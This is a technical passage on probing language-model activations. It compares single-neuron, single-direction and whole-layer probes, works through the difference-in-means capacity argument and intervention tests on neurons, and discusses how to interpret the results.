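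Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, took 200 reasoning problems and 200 factual questions and trained probes to tell them apart from the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, whose layers have 1,024 neurons. The simplest direction $d$ is the average activation vector for reasoning problems minus the average for factual questions. The score of an example $h$ is

$$s = (h-\mu)\cdot\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert},$$

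where $\mu$ is the average over all the training examples. At its best layer, this one number classified 99.75% of held-out examples correctly, which is all but one of the 400. A linear probe with all 1,024 inputs did equally well at its own best layer.

Nabi takes the tie as evidence against an artefact of probe capacity, since the full probe has far more capacity than a single direction. But the direction has plenty of capacity of its own. Suppose that the activations were pure noise, independent and equally variable in all $D$ neurons, with shuffled labels on $n$ training examples. The difference in means would still classify about

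$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{D/n}\right)$$

of the training examples correctly. With $D = 1{,}024$ and $n = 320$, as in five-fold cross-validation on 400 examples, that is 96%. For one neuron fixed in advance it is about 52%. Held-out accuracy would be 50% in both cases, so the real result does show a genuine difference between the two groups. It just says nothing about single neurons.

With two labels, a linear probe's score $w \cdot h + b$ is already a projection onto one direction, and a weighted combination of directions is another direction. The full probe therefore couldn't beat every single direction even if several encoded the distinction, although Nabi reasons that it would. The tie shows only that a simple average finds a direction as good as the one that training finds. Near layer 15, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.73 and both separated the groups almost perfectly,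 so neither is the only direction that works. The task also left little room for differences, since a classifier that only counted words in the text reached 96%. Nabi accordingly limits the claim to these two groups of questions.

A direction can predict a property well even when no single neuron does. In the earlier pooling example, each noisy copy alone is right only 60% of the time, but the average of many copies, which is a single direction, is much more accurate. How closely a property aligns with single neurons also depends on which activations one probes. Gurnee and colleagues expect features to align with hidden units, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately. They see no such reason in the residual stream, where rotating the axes would leave the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. Most of the BERT studies probe layer outputs, so a property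 missing from their single neurons may still lie along one direction.

### What a gap between neuron and layer can show

A small gap on fresh test data shows that one neuron is sufficient for this probe and dataset. It doesn't show that the property is localised in the usual sense, because other neurons might do just as well. A large gap shows that the search found no sufficient neuron, and the reason could be the coding, the search or the layer probe's extra weights. Random sets of the same size narrow this down:

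| Best few neurons | Random set of the same size | Whole layer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Similar to the best few | Localised |
| High | High | Similar to the best few | Many neurons carry the same signal |
| Low | Low | High | Spread over many neurons, or the layer probe memorised |

"Distributed" can describe both of the last two rows, though they are nearly opposites. Almost any small set of neurons is enough in one, while no small set is enough in the other. Running the control task on the layer helps resolve the ambiguity in the last row.

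Gurnee and colleagues found a possible example of the case in the last row. No small set of neurons was enough to distinguish true from false completions of factual statements, and accuracy kept rising until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that the probe detected whether an ending was unexpected for the model rather than whether it was false. A control task at each probe size would show how much of the rise came from extra capacity.

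Even a clear result doesn't show how the neurons jointly represent a property. If a probe on one neuron fails and a probe on three succeeds, each of the three might respond to many unrelated things and be reliable only together, which is known as superposition. Or the property might be a combination of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, which a model could represent with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. Accuracy would rise with each added neuron in both cases, so distinguishing them requires checking what each neuron responds to on its own.

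A neuron can also be sufficient for a probe even if the network does not use it. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by shifting the activations of selected neurons towards the average for another label. With 50 neurons in layer 2, chosen by mean difference, 37% of the model's predictions for Spanish words became the right word in the wrong gender. Setting the same neurons to zero had almost no effect. The mean-difference ranking usually did worse than the other two in probing, but in multilingual BERT it usually did best in this test. However, the test is biased towards this ranking, because the shift is proportional to the same difference in means that the ranking uses. In the medical models of Vankadaru and colleagues, the neurons most associated with hallucination were good for detecting it, but changing them did not reliably correct it.
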